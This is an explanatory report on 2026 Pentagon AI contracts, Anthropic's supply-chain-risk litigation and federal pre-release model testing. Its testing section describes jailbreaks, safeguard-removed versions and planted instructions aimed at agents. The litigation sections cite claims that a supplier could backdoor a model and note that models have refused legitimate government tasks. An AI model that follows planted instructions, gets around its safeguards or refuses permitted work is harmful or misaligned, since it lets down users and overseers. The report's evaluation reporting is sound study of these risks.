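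**Surveillance.** The first version forbade "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with a list of existing authorities, so it also restated the law. After much criticism, OpenAI and the department added language on March 2 that prohibits deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information."

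The new clause adds a real restriction because it forbids something the law may allow. It covers only deliberate surveillance, so an analyst who came across Americans' records while looking for a foreign spy would probably not breach it. OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, could not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This would be a large restriction too, but it is not in the contract language OpenAI published.

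**Technical safeguards.** OpenAI wrote that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, runs the model only in the cloud and involves staff with security clearances. It runs and updates the classifiers itself, so it may be able to detect a breach that Anthropic could not have seen. It might also be able to block a request, which would seem inconsistent with Hegseth's objection to vendors having a veto. OpenAI did not explain what would happen if a classifier blocked a use that the department considered lawful.

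The contract papers do not settle the matter. The Intercept found that the government had redacted the entire section called "System Oversight." The papers also provide for OpenAI engineers to help military staff set up and use the system, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. These engineers would learn a lot about how the military uses the model, but their stated job is to make it work.

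OpenAI considers cloud-only access a barrier to fully autonomous weapons because it thinks they would need a model on the weapon itself. A drone that has to keep fighting after it loses its radio link would need one. But a model in a data center could choose targets for a hundred drones before they take off.

OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks the terms. Ending the contract is a severe remedy for a minor breach, and a company with rivals ready to replace it would hesitate to do it. The Decoder reported that people were asking why the Pentagon accepted restrictions from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic. It probably did so largely because of the wording. Under OpenAI's published contract limits as of February 27, the law and the department's own policies determined what was allowed.

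### What Google and xAI accepted

Google's terms are known mainly from The Information's report, which eWeek summarizes in *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. The contract allows "any lawful government purpose." Both sides agree that Google's AI is not meant for, and "should not be used for," domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control."

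"Should not" is usually weaker in a contract than "shall not." The condition about human oversight could also apply to both uses, in which case the wording would allow mass surveillance with proper human oversight. Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it reportedly has to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The contract therefore adds few limits of its own and weakens the limits that the filters provide.

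Accounts differ on how much Google has acknowledged. The Next Web reported that the company had confirmed the deal, a day after more than 580 employees asked its chief executive to refuse such work. Value the Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* reported that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the company's defense work in an internal memo without directly confirming the contract. He wrote that Google supports a consensus that current AI tools are not appropriate for domestic mass surveillance. This is an opinion about the technology and does not commit Google to stopping a customer who disagrees.

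Google could also point to OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, which had agreed to similar terms, according to Fortune (2026). DW reported that the Pentagon's May agreements were for "lawful operational use."

xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard in February, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). A defense official confirmed the agreement, but neither xAI nor the department has published wording comparable to OpenAI's. A letter from Senator Warren's office to Hegseth cited reports that Grok lacked adequate safeguards, and noted that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had turned up in Google searches.

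The papers that The Intercept obtained from xAI and Google contain no oversight section like OpenAI's. This is only weak evidence that the two companies have no such section, because as of September the government had not released their contracts for classified networks.

### One request under each company's terms

Suppose the security office at an Army base in Virginia buys a year of location records for 200,000 phones that have passed nearby. It wants a model to infer where each owner lives, works and worships, and whom they meet. The model would then list people who might threaten the base. At half an hour per phone, the job would take one analyst 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. A model might finish within days. Assume the department's lawyers have approved the project, though a court might disagree.

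| Terms | Does the contract forbid it? | What else could stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with its two bans | Yes, as mass surveillance of Americans | Claude might refuse, but Anthropic could not see the request |
| OpenAI, February 27 wording | Probably not, if the monitoring is lawful and has some constraints | OpenAI's classifiers might flag or block it |
| OpenAI, with the March 2 addition | Probably yes, as deliberate tracking with purchased data | The same classifiers, and OpenAI's right to end the contract |
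| Google, as reported | Unclear, because an officer's review might count as appropriate oversight | Filters, which Google must help adjust on request |
| xAI, as reported | No | Perhaps Grok's own training |

To get around OpenAI's March clause, the security office could claim that it was looking for foreign agents and had only incidentally processed everyone else's records. A weak alternative would be to claim that it was studying phones, not people, since brokers often sell records with a device number in place of a name. The clause covers "identifiable" information, and the purpose of the project is to find out who owns the phones.

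Anthropic's ban is clearer in this case but becomes vague when fewer people are involved. Amodei supports using AI for lawful counterintelligence, so searching one suspected spy's movements would presumably be acceptable. Searching the movements of 300 people who had visited both the base and a foreign embassy would be harder to classify, and neither Amodei's statement nor the court's account gives a number at which surveillance becomes "mass."

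The department could also avoid the argument by giving the job to Grok. When several companies' models are available on the same network, the department can give a job that one supplier refuses to a different supplier, so a limit that no law requires holds only if every available supplier insists on it.

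## Can the Pentagon exclude a supplier that refuses its terms?

The Pentagon does not have to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes. Anthropic accepts this, as does Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who ruled for the company in August 2026. If the department had let its agreements with Anthropic lapse and bought ChatGPT instead, the company would have had little to sue over. But the government also ordered every federal agency to drop Claude, told defense contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Lin struck down all three measures. A month later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a second supply-chain designation that the Pentagon had issued under a different statute. Claude therefore remains excluded from the Pentagon's systems, but the wider bans have no legal force.

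### From ultimatum to removal order

In an ultimatum that expired at 5:00 p.m. on February 27, Hegseth threatened Anthropic with one of two actions. He might designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its restrictions.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the department to designate the company and that,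 effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, this would bar an airline with a contract to fly troops from using Claude to answer its passengers' emails.

The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael's memo explaining the risk is dated Monday, March 2, the next business day. On March 3 Hegseth signed formal determinations under both statutes, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. The company told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it did not receive the full determination under the second statute until March 19.

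On the morning of March 4, Michael also sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed. Lin dates the removal memo March 5, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's summary of the appeals court's opinion, gives March 6. Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9.

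### The threat to compel Anthropic

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put orders needed for national defense ahead of their other work. It also lets him direct the distribution of scarce materials and services. In 2020 Trump invoked it to make General Motors produce ventilators. An order to deliver Claude Gov to the Pentagon before any other customer would have been a fairly ordinary use of the act.

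It is much less clear that the act could have forced Anthropic to drop its two bans or retrain its model. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or orders something the company does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, and that a Claude trained to refuse less was a product it did not supply. The Pentagon could have answered that the rule is about matters such as price and payment. No court had to decide, because Hegseth did not carry out this threat.

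Lin used the threat as evidence against the designation. Invoking the act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, she wrote, "rather than a threat to it." A supplier can be both, as when the United States for years launched military satellites on rockets with Russian engines. But her inference holds for the danger that the government described. If Hegseth believed that Anthropic might poison a model because of a quarrel over terms, forcing it to keep delivering models on terms it had rejected would have increased that danger.

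### The two statutes

Congress passed the first law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry had left the military open to attacks through its suppliers. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The table draws on Lin's order and the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

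| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system, so as to spy on it, disrupt it or degrade it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it, so as to spy on, disrupt or manipulate its operation |
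| Findings the official must make in writing | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same two findings, and a list of the kinds of action the agency may take |
| Other steps | Consult procurement officials and explain to Congress which milder measures the department considered. Department rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
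| Reach | The Defense Department's national security systems, and technology bought for them | Information technology that an agency or its contractors use in the agency's work |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

The 2018 law describes the risk more broadly. A company that openly insists on its contract terms is hard to call an adversary intent on subversion, but it is a "person," and "manipulate" can describe something a person does for good reasons. Unlike the older law, the 2018 law also gives the supplier the right to hear the accusation and answer it before the exclusion takes effect. Hegseth used the exception for urgent cases to exclude Anthropic before it had that opportunity.

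### The Michael memo

Michael's four-page memo is the only analysis behind the designation under the 2010 law. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Pentagon's reasons in the D.C. Circuit case also came largely from the memo. The table compares the memo's main claims with what Lin found in the court record.

| Claim in the memo | What the record contained |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation | Anthropic cannot reach a deployed copy, and the government stopped defending this claim |
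| Claude could "drift" as Anthropic adds data | A deployed copy does not change |
| The department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party," perhaps with hidden biases or backdoors | The department tests each version before using it, and did not report finding any sabotage when it audited its existing Anthropic software. The government conceded that rival models are just as opaque |
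| Anthropic's restrictive terms amount to an "operational veto" | The two bans had applied for two years, during which the department cleared the company for top-secret work |
| Anthropic demanded a role in approving operations | Michael later said he meant an offer to grant exceptions to the bans by phone |
| Anthropic used the talks for publicity and became hostile in the press | Both sides had aired their views publicly, and their private emails stayed respectful |
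| Anthropic's leaders questioned a military use of Claude | An unnamed executive had raised it with a software vendor. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei told the department he had no objection |

The first two claims were wrong about how the technology works, and Anthropic could have corrected them quickly if the department had shown it the memo. The black-box claim is more serious, but it applies equally to the companies that replaced Anthropic, so the department needed some other reason to distrust Anthropic in particular.

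The memo's reasons for distrust are weak. It says Anthropic's existing contract terms "clearly permitted" the military use that the executive had questioned, so the department apparently did not think it needed the company's consent. The memo's complaint about the press also created a constitutional problem, because it made Anthropic's public statements one of the reasons for penalizing the company.

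Michael was a poor choice to write the assessment because he was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, and the department's rules assign the task to the under secretary for intelligence. He told the court that reorganizations in 2025 had moved AI risk assessments to his office. His office may well have had more expertise in AI, but an intelligence official with no part in the negotiations would have been less likely to mistake a supplier's refusal to compromise for a sign that it was dangerous.

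### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and called its theory "Orwellian" in her ruling (Lee, Ramsden and colleagues, *Two Courts, Two Postures*, 2026). She issued her final ruling on August 27.

The First Amendment forbids the government to retaliate against a company for its speech. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive for the measures, the government had to prove that it would have taken them anyway. It argued that Anthropic would have created the same risk by refusing the contract term silently. Lin noted that the department had worked under Anthropic's bans for two years without calling them a security risk. She also found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record before the dispute became public.

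She also found a problem in the government's filings, where it said that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract allowed. If the department believed that, accepting the "all lawful uses" term would not have removed the risk. Yet Hegseth had offered to drop the matter if Anthropic accepted that term.

The breadth of the measures also counted against the government. A customer worried about sabotage in a targeting system does not need to stop a housing agency from using Claude, or a contractor from using it for unrelated civilian work. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and argued that he could not have meant it literally. Lin replied that the department could have enforced the ban quietly by giving future contracts to firms that complied.

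**Due process.** The Fifth Amendment generally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government labels it a danger and bars it from competing for contracts. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company." That court held that the government must first disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company rebut it, unless there is a particular need for urgency. Lin saw no such urgency in Anthropic's case, since the department itself decides when to install a new version of Claude.

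Lin read "sabotage" and "subvert" in the 2010 law as referring to covert acts, and a company that states its terms openly is not acting covertly. Hegseth had also skipped steps the law required. He declared that no milder measure was available, but neither his determination nor his letters to Congress discussed any. The department could, for example, have kept the version it had already tested and declined new ones while it moved to another supplier.

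Lin also took the government's conduct after the designation as a sign that its stated reasons were a pretext, citing Michael's "very close" email and later talks between officials and Anthropic about its Mythos model. But Anthropic failed to show that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and five agencies won on one claim because they had taken only interim steps against Claude. The ruling leaves the department free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

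### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The appeals court had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April, MeriTalk reported, it refused to suspend the second designation after weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. On September 25 it rejected Anthropic's challenge two to one, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao.

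The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product, within the meaning of the 2018 law, without any bad motive. In its view, Anthropic's control over what each new version of Claude will and will not do was enough to create the risk. The majority also noted that Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion." It added that a dispute over whether the contract's bans covered an overseas operation then under way had left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

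The two courts evidently saw the same operation very differently. Lin described one executive's question, which Amodei had answered in the department's favor. The majority saw a warning of what might happen in the next operation. A commander could reasonably worry about such a question even after getting a good answer. But the operation is weak evidence that Claude itself might refuse, because the question was about the contract and Claude kept working.

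The statute's wording partly supports the majority. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which suggests that it did not require malice for the others. But courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. Sabotage, malicious functions and data theft are all hostile acts, so "otherwise manipulate" may cover only hostile acts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress's own statements describe a different kind of threat.

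On due process, the majority found that the department had notified Anthropic promptly after excluding it and then given it a fair chance to contest the decision. On free speech, it agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but it saw no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the argument. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safeguards since its founding, and the department still gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. When Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, the department kept negotiating, and it excluded Anthropic only after he refused the contract term.

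Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Reason, she concluded that the statute did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the free-speech claim. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition of a supply-chain risk, but this is probably an error, since that would be an odd ground for a dissent.

### Did the government punish speech or a refusal?

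Both courts drew on the timing of events, but the timing doesn't show whether the government was responding to Amodei's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand or to his refusal to accept it. He did both in the same statement on February 26.

Other evidence is more useful, but it is mixed. Hegseth had announced the penalty two days before the statement, and he made it depend on whether Anthropic accepted the contract term, not on whether it stayed silent, which favors the majority. But his deputy's memo listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the things that had raised the risk, and two days after the memo the deputy was trying to close a deal with the company. This favors Lin, because a contract would not have made a real saboteur safe.

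Anthropic's refusal was probably enough to make the Pentagon stop buying Claude, but anger at the public quarrel better explains the order for every agency to stop using it and the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. Judge Lin had to consider all these measures together. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the department's supply chain, which is much easier to explain as a purchasing decision.

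### Why both rulings can stand

Each court ruled on a designation that the other could not review. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under the 2018 law, so Lin had no power over the second designation. The government relied on this separation after she ruled, telling the D.C. Circuit in early September that the two designations were "distinct agency actions," according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

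The different definitions make the statutory rulings compatible. A company could fall outside the definition of an adversary that might subvert a system and still be a person who might manipulate one. The constitutional rulings are much harder to reconcile, since both courts applied the same amendments to nearly the same events. But Lin's court must follow the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and not the D.C. Circuit, so the disagreement can continue until one side loses on appeal or the Supreme Court takes the case.

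Anthropic's victory in California does little to help it at the Pentagon, which needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out. The victory matters more at civilian agencies, which Trump had ordered to stop using Claude, and among contractors that use Claude for work unrelated to defense.

### How far does the majority's reading go?

Every company that trains its own model decides how the next version will behave. OpenAI's control over its safety software may also let it block requests in real time, which Anthropic could not do. xAI accepted the Pentagon's contract term but could still deliver a new version of Grok that behaves differently. If control over new versions creates the risk and motive is irrelevant, all of these companies fit the definition, and so does an ordinary software company that sends out updates or can suspend a customer for breaking its license.

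The three facts about Anthropic's conduct might narrow the ruling, but not by much. Almost every widely used model has refused a legitimate request. OpenAI's contract contains limits that OpenAI could accuse the Pentagon of breaking, and a question about whether a particular operation complies with them could put OpenAI in much the same position as Anthropic.

There is still a good argument for a broad definition. Software that fails during an attack endangers a crew whether the supplier acted out of principle or malice. Congress may have wanted the Pentagon to be able to act on that danger without proving an executive's intent. In a related argument, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute,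 a think tank, also filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

The law's other requirements could limit this broad power. The defense secretary must find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. Usually one would, because the Pentagon can decline a new version, end a contract, or write a clause that forbids contractors to use a certain model in a certain system. The broad definition does limited harm if judges examine those alternatives closely. But if they accept a one-sentence claim that none was available, a secretary could exclude almost any technology supplier after a contract dispute.

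The government told Lin that ordinary purchasing rules would not cover Anthropic as a subcontractor, because the department does not choose its contractors' suppliers. She answered that a separate rule generally bars contractors from giving subcontracts above $45,000 to suspended or debarred companies. But that rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include the ordinary version of Claude, and debarment has its own procedures. A clause in the Pentagon's contracts would be simpler and would not require calling any company a security risk.

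Suppliers have noticed the ruling's breadth. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. The majority found that the Pentagon had not punished speech, but a contractor's lawyer may still advise keeping quiet, because the memo that led to the exclusion included a complaint about the press.

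### The appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic accuses the majority in its petition of giving the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors without any evidence of hostility. The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court rulings, the D.C. Circuit's own precedents and Lin's ruling. The Hesai decision lends some support to the argument about notice.

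Appeals courts grant few requests for a rehearing by the full court. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant this one because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that a rehearing is possible, but a reliable estimate of its likelihood would also need to count the requests the court denied. The Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and Morse still treated the request as undecided on November 20.

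The government's appeal to the Ninth Circuit challenges the temporary order Lin issued in March. Both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. An appeal from a temporary injunction usually becomes moot when the judge issues a permanent one, so the government would have to challenge the August decision to revive the first designation.

### What contractors may do now

A defense contractor may do business with Anthropic. Hegseth wrote in a February 27 post that contractors could not, but government lawyers backed away from that position in court, and the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend advised clients in April that the wider ban had no legal effect. The firm also warned that the designation under the 2018 law still barred Anthropic's products from covered defense work, and the September ruling left that restriction in place.

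For example, a manufacturer that makes both passenger jets and military aircraft is allowed to use Claude to write manuals for the passenger jets. It may also use Claude on a contract with a civilian agency, unless that agency has lawfully chosen to forbid it. It may not build Claude into a maintenance system for the Air Force or hire Anthropic as a subcontractor on that system.

The hard case is an engineer who uses an ordinary Claude subscription to check code for the Air Force system, which does not itself contain Claude. During the California case, the Justice Department said that the designation under the 2010 law would not forbid this, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, published by the law firm Wiley. It also said that the Pentagon could forbid the practice by other means. Lin has since struck down that designation,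 and the government's assurance did not cover the surviving one. In the March memo, the chief information officer also told the Pentagon to write the memo's prohibition into all current and future defense contracts. The manufacturer would therefore need to check the clause in its own contract and get a written answer from the official who manages it.

Many companies may decide that using Claude only for non-Pentagon work is not worth the trouble. Keeping it out of their Pentagon work costs money, and a mistake could put a defense contract at risk. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A supplier excluded only from Pentagon work can therefore lose civilian business as well.

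Before Lin's first order, more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude on a project for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50% to 100% and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The company made this forecast while seeking an injunction, and the government cited Anthropic's revenue growth that spring as evidence against the forecast. Lin gave the growth little weight because her order had blocked the measures by then.

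## What does the government test before a commercial model is released?

The government examines models before their public release because a model that anyone can rent may help criminals and foreign spies as much as it helps American soldiers. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, examines models under agreements with developers. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a second arrangement for models that are especially good at hacking, with the NSA's director deciding which ones qualify. Both arrangements are officially voluntary for developers, but within four weeks of the order, one company had withdrawn two models because of a government directive, and another had cut back a launch at the government's request.

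### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also maintains the country's measurement standards. The Biden administration founded the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. By October 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

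OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the office in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements let evaluators examine models before and after release. By that date, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The announcement mentions no minimum testing period, required tests or power to stop a release.

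The list overlaps only partly with the Pentagon's suppliers. In May, the Pentagon agreed to put technology from eight companies on classified networks. Four of them, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX (through xAI), have agreements with CAISI. NVIDIA and Reflection, which both make open-weight models, do not appear in the announcement.

Security agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. Its founding members in 2024 included the Defense Department, the NSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators with clearances can ask a model questions that could not appear in a public test, such as ones about a real weapon design or a secret flaw in a military network.

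CAISI has few resources for this work. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). CAISI's budget is also one-twentieth of the ceiling on each of the Pentagon's four 2025 awards. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The office has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

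Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a similar report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move could bring CAISI more money and attention, but it could also make the office's findings easier to soften.

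### One test, from access to report

For a closed model, evaluators usually get an account that lets their own software send thousands of prompts, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. If a model is open-weight, evaluators can download it and run it themselves. According to NIST, developers also often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

Those versions matter because a refusal hides what a model can do. If the public version declines to write code that breaks into a server, evaluators know that a safeguard worked once, but not whether the model could write the code for someone who found a better way to ask or stole the weights. Testing both versions lets them measure the model's abilities and its safeguards separately.

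Evaluators often test a model's cyber skills with "capture the flag" challenges. They hide a string of characters in a system with a deliberate weakness, give the model a command line and check whether it finds the string. A program can score the answer, so these tests are easy to repeat. Harder versions put the model in a copy of a company's network or ask it to find unreported flaws in real software.

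The way evaluators count attempts can change the conclusion. Suppose a model gets into a test server once in every 20 tries. Evaluators could truthfully report a 5% success rate. But if the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of getting in at least once.

**Biological and chemical tests.** Evaluators test a model on parts of the process of making a pathogen, because testing the whole process would be too dangerous. They might ask it to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol, plan a harmless piece of genetic engineering or explain why a reaction failed, and then compare its answers with those of specialists. In a more expensive design, beginners attempt safe laboratory work with and without the model's help. A high score shows that the model could give useful advice, but an attacker would still need materials, equipment and some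 manual skill.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI's voluntary tests focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The developer gets the results and can strengthen its safeguards before release. Experts from other agencies may take part in the evaluation and give feedback through the taskforce. CAISI decides what to make public, and it apparently now publishes nothing.

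### Two published evaluations

*Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) reports tests that CAISI's predecessor and the UK's AI Safety Institute ran before the model's release. The American team gave o1 and earlier models a set of 40 public hacking challenges. Of these, o1 solved 18 (45%), while the best of the earlier models solved 14 (35%). The o1 model also solved three cryptography challenges that none of the earlier models had solved.

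The difference was only four challenges, and the challenges were public, so training data might have included some of the solutions. The evaluators also had limited time. A result like this shows that a new model is probably somewhat better than the last one, but not whether the improvement would let a criminal do anything new, which an official deciding on a release would need to know.

CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. These models were already public, and DeepSeek had published its weights, so CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. When evaluators used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with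 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also planted instructions in material that agents would read, to see whether the agents would follow them instead of doing the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to do so as those built on the American frontier models. The jailbreak gap is too large to dismiss, even though an American agency has an obvious reason to publish results that favor American products. Other researchers can also repeat much of the work because DeepSeek's weights are public.

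Developers have long since replaced all the models in both reports. CAISI's evaluators presumably have more recent results, which would be far more useful to buyers, including the military.

### The June 2026 executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for early access. A model that crosses a threshold on the test becomes a "covered frontier model." The order sets no threshold for biological or chemical abilities, so a model that was very good at virology but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

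| Office | Role in early access under the order |
|---|---|
| Director of the NSA | Decides which models are covered, after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials |
| Treasury, Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) | Create the classified test and design the framework with developers |
| Commerce (through NIST), the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser | Advise the three departments |

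The order does not name CAISI, even though the office had been testing models for years. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order also gives no specifics on safety testing. CAISI does have a part in the framework, according to Reuters, but the order gives the decisive judgment to the NSA, a military intelligence agency. The NSA knows more about hacking than any other government office, which is a good reason to choose it, but its job also includes breaking into foreign networks.

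A developer may use the framework to ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and choose "trusted partners" jointly with the government. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set the access period at 90 days.

The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, not from public release, as news reports often say. If a company wanted its partners to have a model on September 1, the government's 30 days could start on August 2. The public might get the model much later, because the order sets no limit on the time between the partners' access and a general launch. The partners are meant to include operators of critical infrastructure, who can use the model to find holes in their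 own systems before attackers have it.

The order does not specify what officials should do if they find something dangerous. It also states that it creates no mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have imposed one, because it invokes no statute that would allow it.

### Which models the framework leaves out

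The resulting framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts American open-weight models, according to people familiar with it cited in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). They expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. SpaceX and Meta might not have to submit their models.

The exemption helps American companies compete with China's cheap open models, and open models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones. But an open model needs testing before release more than an equally capable closed one does, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The developer of a closed model can suspend it if someone discovers a danger after release.

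The order also leaves a gap while a model is used only inside the company that built it. The America First Policy Institute points out that companies' own staff use new models for weeks before anyone outside knows they exist, and estimates that in early 2026 these models were about two months ahead of the public ones. Under the order, a developer can discuss a model while building it, but the 30 days of access depend on a planned release. A model could be stolen or get out of its developer's control before any release is planned.

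### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, a week after the order and long before the framework existed. Fable was a public model derived from Mythos 5, a more capable model for cybersecurity research, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, including people inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees, Lawfare reported. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone within hours. They became available again on July 1.

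*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, says the dispute was partly about a perceived flaw that might let an adversary get around the safeguards. The government has published no test results that would let outsiders judge how serious the flaw was. Such a letter might be justified if the jailbreak reliably produced attacks on power stations, but hardly if it only produced rude text.

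Export controls were an odd remedy in either case, because they restrict what foreigners receive, and an American criminal could have used the same flaw. The letter also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, so it may have kept some of the people best able to repair the models from working on them. The great advantage of export controls was speed, since officials could use an existing power the same day without writing a rule or going to court.

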